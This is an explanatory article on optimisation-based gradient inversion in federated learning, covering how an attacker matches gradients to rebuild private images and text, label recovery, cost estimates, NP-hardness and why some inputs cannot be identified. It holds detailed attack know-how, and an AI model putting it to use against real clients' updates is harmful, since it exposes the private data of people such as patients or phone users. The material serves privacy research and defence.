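# Optimisation-based gradient inversion: what it costs, why its solutions are not unique and why large batches resist it

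## How does an attacker rebuild data by matching gradients?

Gradient inversion is a way to recover private training data from the numbers that a machine-learning system shares instead of the data. The usual setting is federated learning, where many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together without pooling their records. Each participant, or client, computes how the shared model should change to fit its own data better and sends only this change, the update, to a central server. In the optimisation-based form of the attack, an attacker who holds an update starts with a made-up input, computes the update that input would have caused, and adjusts the input until the two updates match. When this succeeds, the made-up input ends up close to the private one.

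McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced and named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They argued that an update can never hold more information than the data behind it and will generally hold much less. A footnote adds that if a model's input is a record of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. They expected dense models, such as image networks, to be harder to attack, "though attacks are still possible". Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, pointed out that an earlier system for collaborative training could leak local data to its own server.

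### What the client sends

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It multiplies by most of these, called weights, and adds the rest, called biases. A loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer. The gradient is a list that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient entry.

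For a batch of B examples, the client averages the B gradients into one. This average has one entry per model parameter, so its length does not depend on B. One of the image networks that McMahan and colleagues trained has 1,663,370 parameters, so its gradient has that many entries whether the batch holds one picture or a hundred.

"Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data" describes two ways to train a shared model from clients' gradients. In FedSGD, each client sends the gradient from one batch, and the server averages the gradients and takes the training step. In FedAvg, each client takes several steps on its own data before sending the result, which greatly reduces communication. A client with 600 examples, a batch size of 50 and 20 passes over its data takes 240 steps before each message. The server knows the weights it sent out, so it can subtract them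 from the weights it receives to get the total change. The attack is easiest to follow for FedSGD with a single example.

The standard attacker is an honest-but-curious server. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, assume it can store and analyse each client's update separately. It knows the model's architecture and current weights because it distributes them, but it may not change the architecture or send out weights chosen to make the attack easier. Such attacks are passive; *ARES* (2026) contrasts them with active attacks, in which a malicious server tampers with the model. The passive attacker still has a substantial advantage because it sees each client's update before combining it with the others.

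### One input, one division

For some layers the attacker needs no search at all. A fully connected layer multiplies its whole input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector of biases $b$, so that $z = Wx + b$. Each row of $W$, with its own entry of $b$, feeds one output unit. Let $s_r$ be the rate at which the loss changes with the output $z_r$. The bias $b_r$ enters $z_r$ directly, so its gradient is $s_r$. The weight $W_{rj}$ enters multiplied by the input value $x_j$, so its gradient is $s_r x_j$. Row $r$ of the weight gradient is therefore the input scaled by $s_r$, and the bias gradient is the scale factor:

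$$x_j = \frac{\partial L/\partial W_{rj}}{\partial L/\partial b_r}$$

Suppose the private input is (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and $s_r$ is −0.4. The client sends the weight-gradient row (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) and the bias gradient −0.4. Dividing the row by the bias gradient recovers the input exactly.

Phong and colleagues had shown this for a single neuron or layer. Geiping and colleagues proved that it holds for any fully connected layer with a bias, wherever it sits in the network and whatever the other layers are, as long as at least one of its bias gradients is not zero. If all the layers are fully connected, the attacker can work back to the network's input. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) extended the formula to layers without a bias, provided the attacker already knows the derivative from the layer above.

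Image networks usually start with convolutional layers rather than a fully connected one. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the picture and reuses the same weights at every position. The gradient of each weight is therefore a sum over all positions, and division can't separate the terms. The layer may also provide too few equations to solve for the pixels. A 3×3 grid over a grey 32×32 image has nine weights, so it gives nine gradient entries for 1,024 unknown pixels, and even 64 such grids give only 576. According to *R-GAP* (2020), solving a layer from its gradient alone requires as many independent equations as input values, and a convolutional layer can easily have fewer. Most classifiers do end in a fully connected layer, but division there recovers only that layer's input, which is a set of processed features, so the attacker still has to find the picture.

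Batches cause a different problem, because the division then returns a mixture of inputs. Suppose the batch has a second private input, (0.7, 0.4, 0.0), for which the same unit has $s_r$ = −0.1. The server now sees averaged gradients, and the quotient is (0.3, 0.8, 0.4), which is 80% of the first input plus 20% of the second. Neither the inputs nor the percentages appear separately in the update. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) gives the general form, in which each quotient is a combination of the inputs with coefficients that add up to one. Some coefficients can be negative when $s_r$ has opposite signs for different examples, and then the quotient may not look like a valid image.

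### The matching loop

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) replaced the division with a search that works, in principle, for any network whose gradient the attacker can differentiate. The attacker fills a dummy input with random noise and gives it a dummy label, then feeds both through the shared model and computes the gradient as a client would. After measuring the distance between this dummy gradient and the observed one, the attacker calculates how that distance changes with each pixel of the dummy input and adjusts the pixels to reduce it. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, unlike in ordinary training.

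With $g$ for the observed gradient and $g(x', y')$ for the one that the dummy input $x'$ and dummy label $y'$ produce, the objective is

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; \lVert g(x', y') - g \rVert^2$$

A model with one weight is enough to see the loop turn. Let the weight $w$ be 1 and the loss on an input $x$ be $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx)^2$, so that the gradient is $x^2$. The private input is 0.5 and the server receives 0.25. The attacker starts at 0.8, where the dummy gradient is 0.64 and the squared distance about 0.152. The slope of that distance with respect to the dummy input is about 1.25. A step of one tenth of the slope moves the dummy input to 0.675, and the squared distance falls to about 0.042. Further steps bring it to 0.5. (From −0.8 the same procedure ends at −0.5, which also has the gradient 0.25, so a perfect match does not by itself prove that the attacker has the right input.)

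Each iteration takes one forward pass and two backward passes (*A Survey on Gradient Inversion*, 2022). The first backward pass produces the dummy gradient, and the second differentiates the distance between the dummy and true gradients with respect to the dummy input. The attack therefore needs the network's second derivatives, which influenced the original experiments.

Zhu and colleagues minimised the squared distance between the gradients with L-BFGS, an optimiser that chooses each step using curvature estimated from its recent steps. They optimised the label along with the image, as a vector of class scores. To keep the network smooth, they replaced its ReLU units with sigmoids and removed the strides, which make convolutional layers skip positions. On handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces, the recovered images were almost identical to the originals, apart from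 a few stray pixels. The attack also worked on text. The dummy input was a sequence of word embeddings (the vectors a language model uses for words), and at the end the attacker replaced each vector with the nearest real word.

The paper states that the attack can happen at any point in training, but all of its experiments used smooth, untrained networks with randomly initialised weights.

### Reading the label from the last layer

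Optimising the image and label together proved unreliable. In *iDLG*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) reran the method 1,000 times on each of three datasets. It recovered the right label in 89.9% of runs for handwritten digits, 83.3% for photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) and 79.1% for faces. They also noticed that they did not need to search for the label.

A classifier turns its final scores into probabilities that add up to one. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. If three classes have predicted probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the third is correct, the gradients are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7. Only the true class has a negative gradient, however good or bad the prediction was. The client sends the gradients of the weights rather than these score gradients, but each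 class has its own row of weights in the last layer, and that row's gradient is the class's score gradient times the features entering the layer. After a ReLU or a sigmoid those features are never negative, so the attacker can identify the label by finding the row with negative entries. In the same experiments this rule was right every time, and the image search that followed converged faster.

Zhao and colleagues state that the rule needs the gradient of each example separately. *See through Gradients* (2021) extends it to batches by assuming that no label occurs twice, which is reasonable for a small batch drawn from 1,000 classes but much less so for a batch drawn from ten. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) offers a method that does not need this assumption and also handles the multi-step updates of FedAvg.

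Common training tricks can also change the sign. Label smoothing, for example, might lower the target for the true class from 1 to 0.9. If the model then predicts that class with probability 0.95, the difference is +0.05 and its row is no longer negative. Since the differences over all classes add up to zero, at least one wrong class now has a negative row, and the rule points to the wrong label. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Liang and He, 2024) gives a solution for single images. Each row of the last layer's gradient is a scaled copy of the same features, so one unknown scale factor determines both the features and the label, and the attacker can search for it. The method recovered smoothed and mixed labels in more than 95% of cases in most settings; the lowest rate was 88.3%, for mixed labels on an untrained AlexNet. The attacker must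 know which kind of label modification the client used. For ordinary labels and single images, though, later work mostly treats the label as known and searches only for the picture.

### Cosine distance and the move to ReLU networks

Practical image networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero, so their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. These slopes are factors in the model's gradient, so the dummy gradient can also jump when a small change to the dummy image pushes a unit across zero. L-BFGS estimates curvature from how the slope of the objective changes between steps. Geiping and colleagues note that this amounts to approximating third derivatives of the network, and that the higher derivatives of ReLU networks are discontinuous.

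They therefore switched to Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train networks, which keeps running averages of past slopes but does not use them to model curvature. They also gave it only the sign of each pixel's slope, a technique from research on adversarial examples, where people also search for an input that produces a desired effect inside a network.

The other change was to the distance. A gradient has a length and a direction. In their account the length mostly reflects how well the model already fits the example, and it shrinks as training goes on, while the direction carries the information about the picture. They replaced the squared distance with one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. They also added a weak prior, total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

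$$\min_{x' \in [0,1]^n} \; 1 - \frac{\langle g(x', y),\, g \rangle}{\lVert g(x', y) \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert} + \alpha \, \mathrm{TV}(x')$$

Here $y$ is the label, already recovered, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the prior.

The table compares the methods by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), giving the mean and standard deviation over 100 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is $-10 \log_{10}$ of the mean squared error between reconstruction and original, in decibels (dB). The typical pixel is off by a tenth of the full range at 20 dB and by a hundredth at 40 dB. LeNet is the shallow, smooth network from the 2019 experiments, and ResNet20-4 is a deeper network with ReLU units.

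| Network | Weights | Squared distance with L-BFGS (dB) | Cosine distance, total variation and Adam (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | untrained | 46.25 ± 12.66 | 18.00 ± 3.33 |
| LeNet | trained | 13.24 ± 5.44 | 18.08 ± 4.27 |
| ResNet20-4 | untrained | 10.29 ± 5.38 | 19.83 ± 2.96 |
| ResNet20-4 | trained | 6.90 ± 2.80 | 13.95 ± 3.38 |

The older method does far better in the case it was built for, but worse in the other three. A flat grey rectangle scores about 10.8 dB against an image whose pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so scores of 10.29 and 6.90 dB are failures. The comparison did not favour the newer method, which ran Adam once per image, while the older method ran L-BFGS with several restarts.

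ReLU explains only part of the results in the table. LeNet is smooth with or without training, but training its weights lowers the older method's result by 33 dB and leaves the cosine method's unchanged. This fits the argument about gradient length, although the two methods differ in both distance and optimiser. A smaller test on ten images, with a trained ResNet-18, changed these separately and found that the optimiser mattered most, at least on that network. The full method reached 20.12 dB. Restoring the squared distance reduced this to 15.13 dB, and restoring L-BFGS reduced it to 5.13 dB. Removing total variation had almost no effect (19.96 dB).

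The attacks in both papers are now outdated, but their objective is still in use. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of the optimisation-based attack that covers both, in which the attacker restores the label and then minimises a distance between gradients plus a weighted prior. *TIP* (2026), a paper on defences, still presents the squared and cosine distances as the standard choices. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) applies cosine matching to vision transformers that clients fine-tune through small added weight matrices. In that attack, a generator network produces the candidate image, and the attacker adjusts the generator and its input instead of the pixels.

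### What the image scores can hide

On ResNet20-4, the cosine method's PSNR was almost 6 dB lower with trained weights than with untrained ones, yet Geiping and colleagues say the reconstructions from the trained network look better. PSNR compares each pixel with the pixel in the same place, so an object that has shifted slightly lowers the score as if it were missing. In their larger reconstructions from a trained network, few objects kept their original position, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice.

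Two other scores are designed to reflect human perception more closely. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure, and runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for identical images. LPIPS passes both images through a trained network and measures the distance between the internal features it produces for each, so lower is better. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, tested such measures against human choices between two distorted versions of a picture. Squared pixel error and SSIM each matched the human choices about 63% of the time, and all the deep-feature measures did better.

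PSNR and SSIM can give conflicting results. *LOKI* (2023) describes matching a reconstruction to its original by picking the picture in the batch with the highest score. The picture with the highest PSNR was the wrong one, at 16.45 dB with an SSIM of 0.17. The right one had a PSNR of only 12.04 dB, but an SSIM of 0.88. Dark backgrounds cause a different error. If most of an image is black, a reconstruction that gets only the black part right can still score well, so *LightSplit* (2026) also reports scores for the foreground alone.

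Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, tested how well the scores match human judgement of a leak. They attacked 14 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 with the method of Geiping and colleagues, and five annotators tried to name the object in each reconstruction. They then ranked the classifiers from most to least leaky, first by human recognition and then by each score. Kendall's rank correlation with the human ranking, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. A defence can therefore do better on one of these scores without making the pictures harder to recognise. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, report that the field still has no agreed measure.

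Human recognition is also an imperfect measure of how much a reconstruction leaks. Geiping and colleagues noticed that trained networks shift reconstructions towards features typical of the class. In one example, a capercaillie had bluer feathers than in the original photograph. An annotator who correctly says "bird" may be recognising features the model learned from other birds. The attacker could also have read the class from the last layer's gradients before starting the image search, so the leak that matters is what the reconstruction reveals beyond the label.

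## How much computation does an attack need?

A client computes its gradient once. An attacker who tries to match that gradient has to compute a new dummy gradient at every iteration, and usually needs thousands of iterations. The total cost is roughly a product:

$$\text{cost} \approx c \times B \times T \times R \times S$$

Here $c$ is the work for one dummy image in one iteration, $B$ is the batch size, $T$ is the number of iterations in a run, $R$ is the number of starts, and $S$ is the number of attack settings the attacker tries, such as different strengths of the prior. The network and the batch determine $c \times B$, the work per iteration. No known formula bounds $T$, $R$ or $S$, so the only estimates come from experiments.

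### Differentiating through a gradient

To adjust the dummy image $x'$, the attacker needs to know how the distance $D$ between the two gradients changes with each pixel. The distance depends on the dummy gradient $g$, which in turn depends on the pixels, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x'} D = J^\top v, \qquad J = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x'}, \qquad v = \frac{\partial D}{\partial g}$$

In the one-weight example above, the dummy gradient is $x'^2$ and the dummy input starts at 0.8, so $v$ is 2 × (0.64 − 0.25) = 0.78 and $J$ is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Their product, about 1.25, is the slope the attacker used.

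$J$ has an entry for every pair of a parameter and a pixel, so a network with 1,663,370 parameters and a grey 28×28 image would give it 1.3 billion entries. Automatic differentiation software avoids building $J$. It records each operation of the backward pass that produced the dummy gradient, then works backwards through that record to compute $J^\top v$ directly, which is why people call the procedure a double backward pass.

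By a rough count of matrix multiplications, an attack iteration takes a little over twice the computation of a training step on the same batch, before software overhead. A training step needs about three multiplications per layer. One is for the forward pass, one sends the error signal back to the layer below, and one computes the weight gradient. The attack also differentiates through these calculations with respect to the image, which adds about four more per layer.

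The attack also uses more memory than training. During training, the software can discard each layer's stored values once the backward pass has moved past that layer, but during the attack it has to keep them, along with the intermediate results of the first backward pass, until the second backward pass has used both.

Time and memory per iteration both grow roughly in proportion to the batch size B, because every dummy image has to pass through the network. (A GPU processes small batches in parallel, so the clock time may rise more slowly at first.) A convolutional layer repeats the same work at every position, so a 224×224 image takes about 49 times as much computation as a 32×32 one. In a vision transformer, part of the computation grows faster than the number of pixels, because attention compares every patch with every other patch. Adding layers increases computation about linearly, while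 doubling the number of channels in every convolutional layer roughly quadruples it. If the client uses FedAvg, each iteration must also simulate the client's local steps.

Some attacks also need higher numerical precision. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked YOLOv8-nano, a small object detector. The objective varied by only about $10^{-10}$ on the way from random noise to the true image. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, which is far too coarse to register such a change. The attack returned a uniform image in single precision and recovered faint structure in double precision, which takes twice the memory per number and is slower on most GPUs.

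### Why L-BFGS struggles with ReLU networks

L-BFGS is meant to reduce the number of iterations by choosing better steps. It estimates curvature by dividing the change in slope over a recent step by the distance moved, and it takes longer steps where the curvature is lower.

This works well on smooth networks, but a ReLU unit can distort the estimate. Suppose a step of 0.001 in one pixel pushes a unit across zero, and the slope jumps by 0.5. The estimated curvature is then 500. L-BFGS divides the slope by about this number to set its next step, so the pixel hardly moves, even if the objective is almost straight on both sides of the jump. A jump in the other direction makes the estimate negative, and implementations usually discard such measurements. Adam never divides a change in slope by a distance, so a single jump affects it much less. This may explain why the choice of optimiser mattered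 so much when Geiping and colleagues attacked a trained ResNet-18, although their test doesn't isolate the cause.

L-BFGS also needs more memory than Adam for the data it keeps between steps. Zhu and colleagues kept a history of 100 steps, which means storing 200 vectors, each as long as the dummy input. This is trivial for one small colour photograph, but for 16 colour images at 224×224 it takes about 1.9 gigabytes in single precision. Adam's two running averages would take about 20 megabytes.

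Iteration counts for the two optimisers are not directly comparable. Zhu and colleagues report 1,200 iterations for images, with the L-BFGS maximum iteration setting at 20. In PyTorch, which they used, that maximum applies to the inner steps of each optimiser call, and every inner step needs its own double backward pass. If the 1,200 iterations were calls, the attack may have used up to 24,000 passes. Geiping and colleagues built their comparison on the same code and ran the older method on LeNet from 16 starts of 300 iterations each, or 4,800 in total. Their own method also ran for 4,800 iterations, from a single start, yet they report that it took significantly less time.

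### Iterations, restarts and settings

The number of iterations depends on the private image and the batch as well as the method. Zhu and colleagues found that faces took longer to recover than handwritten digits on a clean background, and that larger batches took longer than smaller ones. Updating all the dummy images in a batch together was too slow to be useful, but updating one image at a time, in rotation, converged quickly and stably.

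Published iteration counts are often higher than a successful attack needs. Geiping and colleagues used up to 24,000 iterations in some experiments, but call their numbers conservative and say that an image is often recognisable much earlier. Valadi and colleagues found that when their attack on Swin-T, a vision transformer, worked, recognisable structure appeared within the first few iterations and stayed there. An attacker could therefore give up early on runs that show nothing. A researcher who wants to show that an attack fails can't stop early, because a longer run might have worked, and much of the computation in the larger studies goes into ruling out that possibility.

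Restarts are necessary because the objective has many local minima, and the random starting image affects which one the search reaches. Suppose each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

$$R = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This gives 29 runs if $p$ is 10% and 299 if it is 1%. But nobody knows $p$ in advance for a given image and network. The attacker can choose a result without seeing the original by keeping the one with the lowest objective value, although it may not be the best reconstruction.

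Geiping and colleagues say that restarts improve their attack moderately but require significantly more computation, so they left restarts out of most experiments. They did use them when testing network width, where they varied the number of channels in a ResNet-18 from 16 to 128. Results on the wider networks differed more from run to run, but with several restarts the reconstructions improved from a PSNR of 19 dB on the narrowest network to almost 23 dB on the widest. Widening the network therefore didn't make the data any safer, though it did increase the computation the attack needs. Eight times as many channels means about 64 times as much work in most layers, and the restarts multiply this again.

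The attacker must also choose settings. Valadi and colleagues searched over the weight of total variation (from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1}$), the weight on matching normalisation statistics, and the step size (from $10^{-4}$ to $10^2$). A Bayesian optimiser used the results of earlier trials to choose the next combination. They estimate that a single run takes about $10^4$ iterations and an attack with a settings search about $10^5$, which is part of why they developed a feasibility test that needs less computation.

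They searched for the settings that produced the highest SSIM, which a real attacker couldn't measure without the original image. An attacker could instead compute the gradients of public images on the shared model and tune the attack until it recovers those images. The attacker would need to run this search only once and could reuse the settings on many clients' updates, though they might not suit every private image. Geiping and colleagues warn that the best settings depend on the scenario, so a failure with the default settings does not show that the data is safe.

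### The cost of attacking 16 images

Bouros and Liavas, in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, ran every attack for 25,000 iterations, with two random starts where the method allowed it. For a batch of 16 images the number of image-level double backward passes is

$$25{,}000 \times 2 \times 16 = 800{,}000$$

The client needed only 16 ordinary passes to compute the gradient. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained a small fully connected network for 20 passes over the 50,000 training images, which took a million image-level training steps. A double backward pass takes a little over twice as much computation as a training step, so attacking one batch of 16 takes nearly twice as much as training the model.

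The table sets this beside the other attacks. A pass here means a double backward pass for one image.

| Attack | Iterations per run | Runs | Images | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, L-BFGS | 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 1,200, or up to 24,000 with inner steps |
| Older method as rerun by Geiping and colleagues, LeNet | 300 | 16 | 1 | at least 4,800 |
| Older method as rerun by Geiping and colleagues, ResNet20-4 | 300 | 8 | 1 | at least 2,400 |
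| Geiping and colleagues, Adam | 4,800 | 1 | 1 | 4,800 |
| Valadi and colleagues, single run | about 10,000 | 1 | 1 | about 10,000 |
| Valadi and colleagues, with settings search | about 10,000 | about 10 | 1 | about 100,000 |
| Bouros and Liavas | 25,000 | 2 | 16 | 800,000 |

These are the budgets researchers chose, so they don't show the minimum an attack needs. The computation per pass also varies between rows, because the networks and image sizes differ.

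Bouros and Liavas kept the number of iterations and starts the same for larger batches. At 256 images, the computation rises to 12.8 million passes, but the results are much worse. For the cosine-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues, the average LPIPS worsened from 0.206 at 16 images to 0.597 at 256. Because Bouros and Liavas kept the search length fixed, we can't tell how much of this loss a longer search would recover.

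Extra computation did help when the attacker used it to optimise more dummy images. Optimising 32 dummy images for a batch that held 16 doubled the work per iteration and improved the same attack's LPIPS from 0.206 to 0.155. The improved score counts only the 16 best reconstructions, so the attacker would have to recognise and discard the other 16 to achieve it.

### From iterations to GPU hours

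Converting these counts into hours requires the time per iteration, which depends on the network, the batch and the hardware. Bouros and Liavas used two starts totalling 50,000 iterations, which would take about 83 minutes at a tenth of a second each, or about 14 hours at one second each. They ran their fully connected networks on an NVIDIA L4 and VGG-16, a large convolutional network, on a much more powerful A100, so an hour of GPU time can mean different amounts of computation even within one paper.

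Measured times would be more useful than iteration counts for judging the threat. A conference reviewer of the paper by Geiping and colleagues asked how many images out of a given number the attack reconstructed well, and how much computation it used. Both figures matter because a short run that rarely works may use more computation per recovered image than a long run that usually works. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to this by estimating the computation needed to recover a single image under each defence tested. By that measure, a defence can be worth having even if it only increases the computation an attack needs.

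Inverting an image generator is a related problem that gives a sense of scale. It means searching for the input that makes the generator produce a given picture, and each step needs only an ordinary backward pass. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) report in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* that this takes several minutes on average for one handwritten digit and may need several restarts.

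An honest-but-curious server can store the updates and attack them long after training has finished, and it can run the restarts in parallel. Computation still limits how many updates it can attack. An attack that takes 14 GPU hours is practical for one hospital's update, but repeating it for 10,000 updates would take 140,000 GPU hours.

### What NP-hardness rules out

All these computing requirements come from particular search methods, and a better algorithm might avoid them. Complexity theory suggests some limits on how much better an algorithm could be. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give such a method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists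 (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

Wang, Lee and Lei (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, state that gradient inversion is NP-complete even for a single example. They say this follows directly from a theorem of Lei and colleagues, which concerns a network's output rather than its gradient. Lei and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input to a given ReLU network produces a target output is NP-complete, both for two-layer networks whose inputs can only be +1 or −1 and for four-layer networks with real-valued inputs.

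The proofs build a network that encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", and the task is to make every clause true at once. Li, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *MixCon*, give a version that is easy to follow. Each variable becomes an input, with −1 for true and +1 for false, and each clause becomes a ReLU unit. For "a or b or c" the unit computes

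$$\max(0,\; a + b + c - 2)$$

If all three variables are false, the result is 1. If at least one is true, the sum is at most 1 and the result is 0. Other units output the absolute value of each input. The target output is 0 for every clause and 1 for every absolute value, so any input that produces it must consist of +1s and −1s that satisfy every clause. A fast method for inverting every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

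Lei and colleagues proved that finding an input with a given output is hard, and their result extends to matching gradients when the client's gradient is exactly zero. Suppose the loss is the squared error, the attacker knows the label, and the output layer has biases. The gradient for these biases is proportional to the output minus the label, so an all-zero gradient means that the output equals the label. Conversely, any input with that output has an all-zero gradient. Matching the gradient is therefore the same task as finding an input with that output.

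But these proofs establish hardness in a case that attackers will seldom meet. The networks in them are fully connected, so an attacker can recover a single input by division if even one bias gradient in the first layer is not zero. Geiping and colleagues note that gradients are rarely entirely zero, even in trained networks. The proofs do not settle how hard the problem is for convolutional networks or for batches, where simple division fails.

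An attacker doesn't need an exact answer, but Li and colleagues proved that even getting close to a target output is hard for two-layer ReLU networks, unless RP = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised method. However, their definition of "close" is extremely strict. The permitted error shrinks as variables appear in more clauses, and the proof as written allows for at least ten million clauses per variable, which puts the root-mean-square error per output below two billionths. The theorem doesn't rule out a fast method that gets within one per cent, and like the exact version it applies to outputs, not gradients.

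Worst-case hardness also doesn't imply that typical networks are hard to invert. Lei and colleagues themselves showed that inversion takes only polynomial time, with high probability, if the weights are random and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. Each layer's output then gives enough linear equations to solve for its input, so the attacker can work backwards one layer at a time. Wang and colleagues follow their NP-completeness statement with an efficient algorithm for recovering a batch from the gradient of a sufficiently wide network with random weights. Neither result covers trained image networks, but both show that fast attacks can exist for large families of networks even though the general problem is NP-complete. The hardness proofs also don't use natural images, which have regularities an attacker can exploit.

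Some papers argue that inversion takes exponential time. Li and colleagues derived such a bound from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) derived one for exact inversion from a stronger version of the hypothesis. OpenAI's AI has since refuted the original hypothesis, and therefore the stronger version too. Lance Fortnow reports in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that the proof was machine-checked and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The exponential bounds are therefore no longer supported, although this does not make inversion easy.

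The NP-completeness results do not depend on either version of the hypothesis. If P ≠ NP, they show that no polynomial-time method works on every network, but the worst-case time could still lie between polynomial and exponential, for example at $n^{\log n}$ for an input of size $n$.

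## Why can different inputs produce the same update?

If two inputs produce exactly the same update, an attacker can't work out from it which one the client used, however much computation they do. In the one-weight model above, the inputs 0.5 and −0.5 both give the gradient 0.25. An input is identifiable if no other input produces its gradient. The simplest case to look at first is one example and one gradient, because batches add further ambiguity by mixing examples and losing their order.

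### Counting pixels and gradient entries

Each gradient entry gives the attacker one equation, and each pixel is one unknown. The network with 1,663,370 parameters gives more than 2,000 equations for every pixel of a grey 28×28 image. Wang and colleagues also count the label as an unknown, so an input with $d$ values has $d + 1$ unknowns. They state that the model needs at least that many parameters for the attacker to identify the input.

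When there are fewer equations than unknowns, some different inputs must produce the same gradient. For example, every point on a line satisfies the single equation $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. The same is true of nonlinear equations, because a continuous function from a region with $n$ dimensions into fewer dimensions must send some different points to the same point. Geiping and colleagues compare this case to restoring an image from incomplete data.

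The rule assumes that pixels can take any value. Real pixels are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the single number $256x_1 + x_2$ determines both $x_1$ and $x_2$. An attacker can also use priors to choose the most plausible solution. Neither exception makes the gradient alone enough to recover arbitrary inputs.

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution either, because some may repeat others, as $2x_1 + 2x_2 = 2$ repeats the one above. A system of linear equations has at most one solution if the number of independent equations, called the rank, equals the number of unknowns.

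Nonlinear equations have no such rule. The equation $x^2 = 0.25$ has two solutions, and adding $x^4 = 0.0625$ removes neither. ReLU units can be worse, because a ReLU outputs 0 for both −1 and −2, and even a thousand copies of it would not distinguish them. If the rank of the matrix $J$ from the double backward pass equals the number of pixels, every input very close to the real one has a different gradient, but an input far away may still have the same one.

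Chen and Campbell say that the mapping from images to gradients is generally far from one-to-one. In *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021) say that the inversion problem is often under-determined even when the gradient has far more entries than the input. They support this with a construction called twin data.

### Twin data

Junyi Zhu and Matthew Blaschko introduced twin data in *R-GAP*. They consider a classifier with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and a single output score. The margin $m$ is the score multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss and its slope are

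$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = \frac{-1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

Suppose the network uses ReLU units and has no biases. The attacker can multiply every weight in a layer by its gradient entry and add up the results. The total is the same for every layer:

$$m \, \frac{d\ell}{dm} = \frac{-m}{1 + e^{m}}$$

The attacker knows this number and needs to work out $m$. If the prediction is wrong, the number is positive and only one margin fits. If the prediction is correct, the number is negative and two margins usually fit. As $m$ grows from zero, the expression falls to about −0.28 at $m \approx 1.28$ and then rises back towards zero, so it takes each value in between twice. For example, it is about −0.189 at both $m = 0.5$ and $m \approx 2.51$.

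In a ReLU network without biases, an input and a scaled-down copy of it can produce the same gradient. Suppose the private input has a margin of 2.51. Multiplying the input by 0.20 multiplies the activations in every layer by 0.20 and leaves the same ReLU units switched on, so the margin drops to 0.5. The gradient of a weight is the activation entering it times the error signal coming back from the loss. The activations are now about five times smaller, but the slope of the loss has gone from −0.075 to −0.378, which makes the error signal about five times larger. The two changes cancel for every weight, regardless of the network's size.

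The twin is therefore the same picture at a fifth of its brightness, or a fifth of its contrast if the client first subtracts the average colour. *R-GAP* describes twins as smaller than the real data, which is true when the real image's margin is above 1.28. Below that, the twin is brighter and may not be a valid image. An input that the model classifies confidently has a very faint twin, scaled by a factor of 0.014 at a margin of 5.

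To see whether an attack could end up at the twin, Zhu and Blaschko added a little noise to the twin and started the 2019 matching attack from there. The attack converged to the twin rather than the real image. They suggest that this partly explains why the attack is so sensitive to its starting point, especially once the network has had some training. The test shows that the twin is a solution an optimiser can reach, but it doesn't show how often a random start leads there, because the attack began right next to it.

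The construction fails if the network has a bias. A bias's gradient is the error signal alone, with no smaller activation to offset it, so the twin would give a bias gradient five times too large. A single bias on the output is enough, because its gradient, $-y/(1+e^m)$, is different for every margin $m$. Equivalently, a bias is the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and the twin would need that input to be 0.20.

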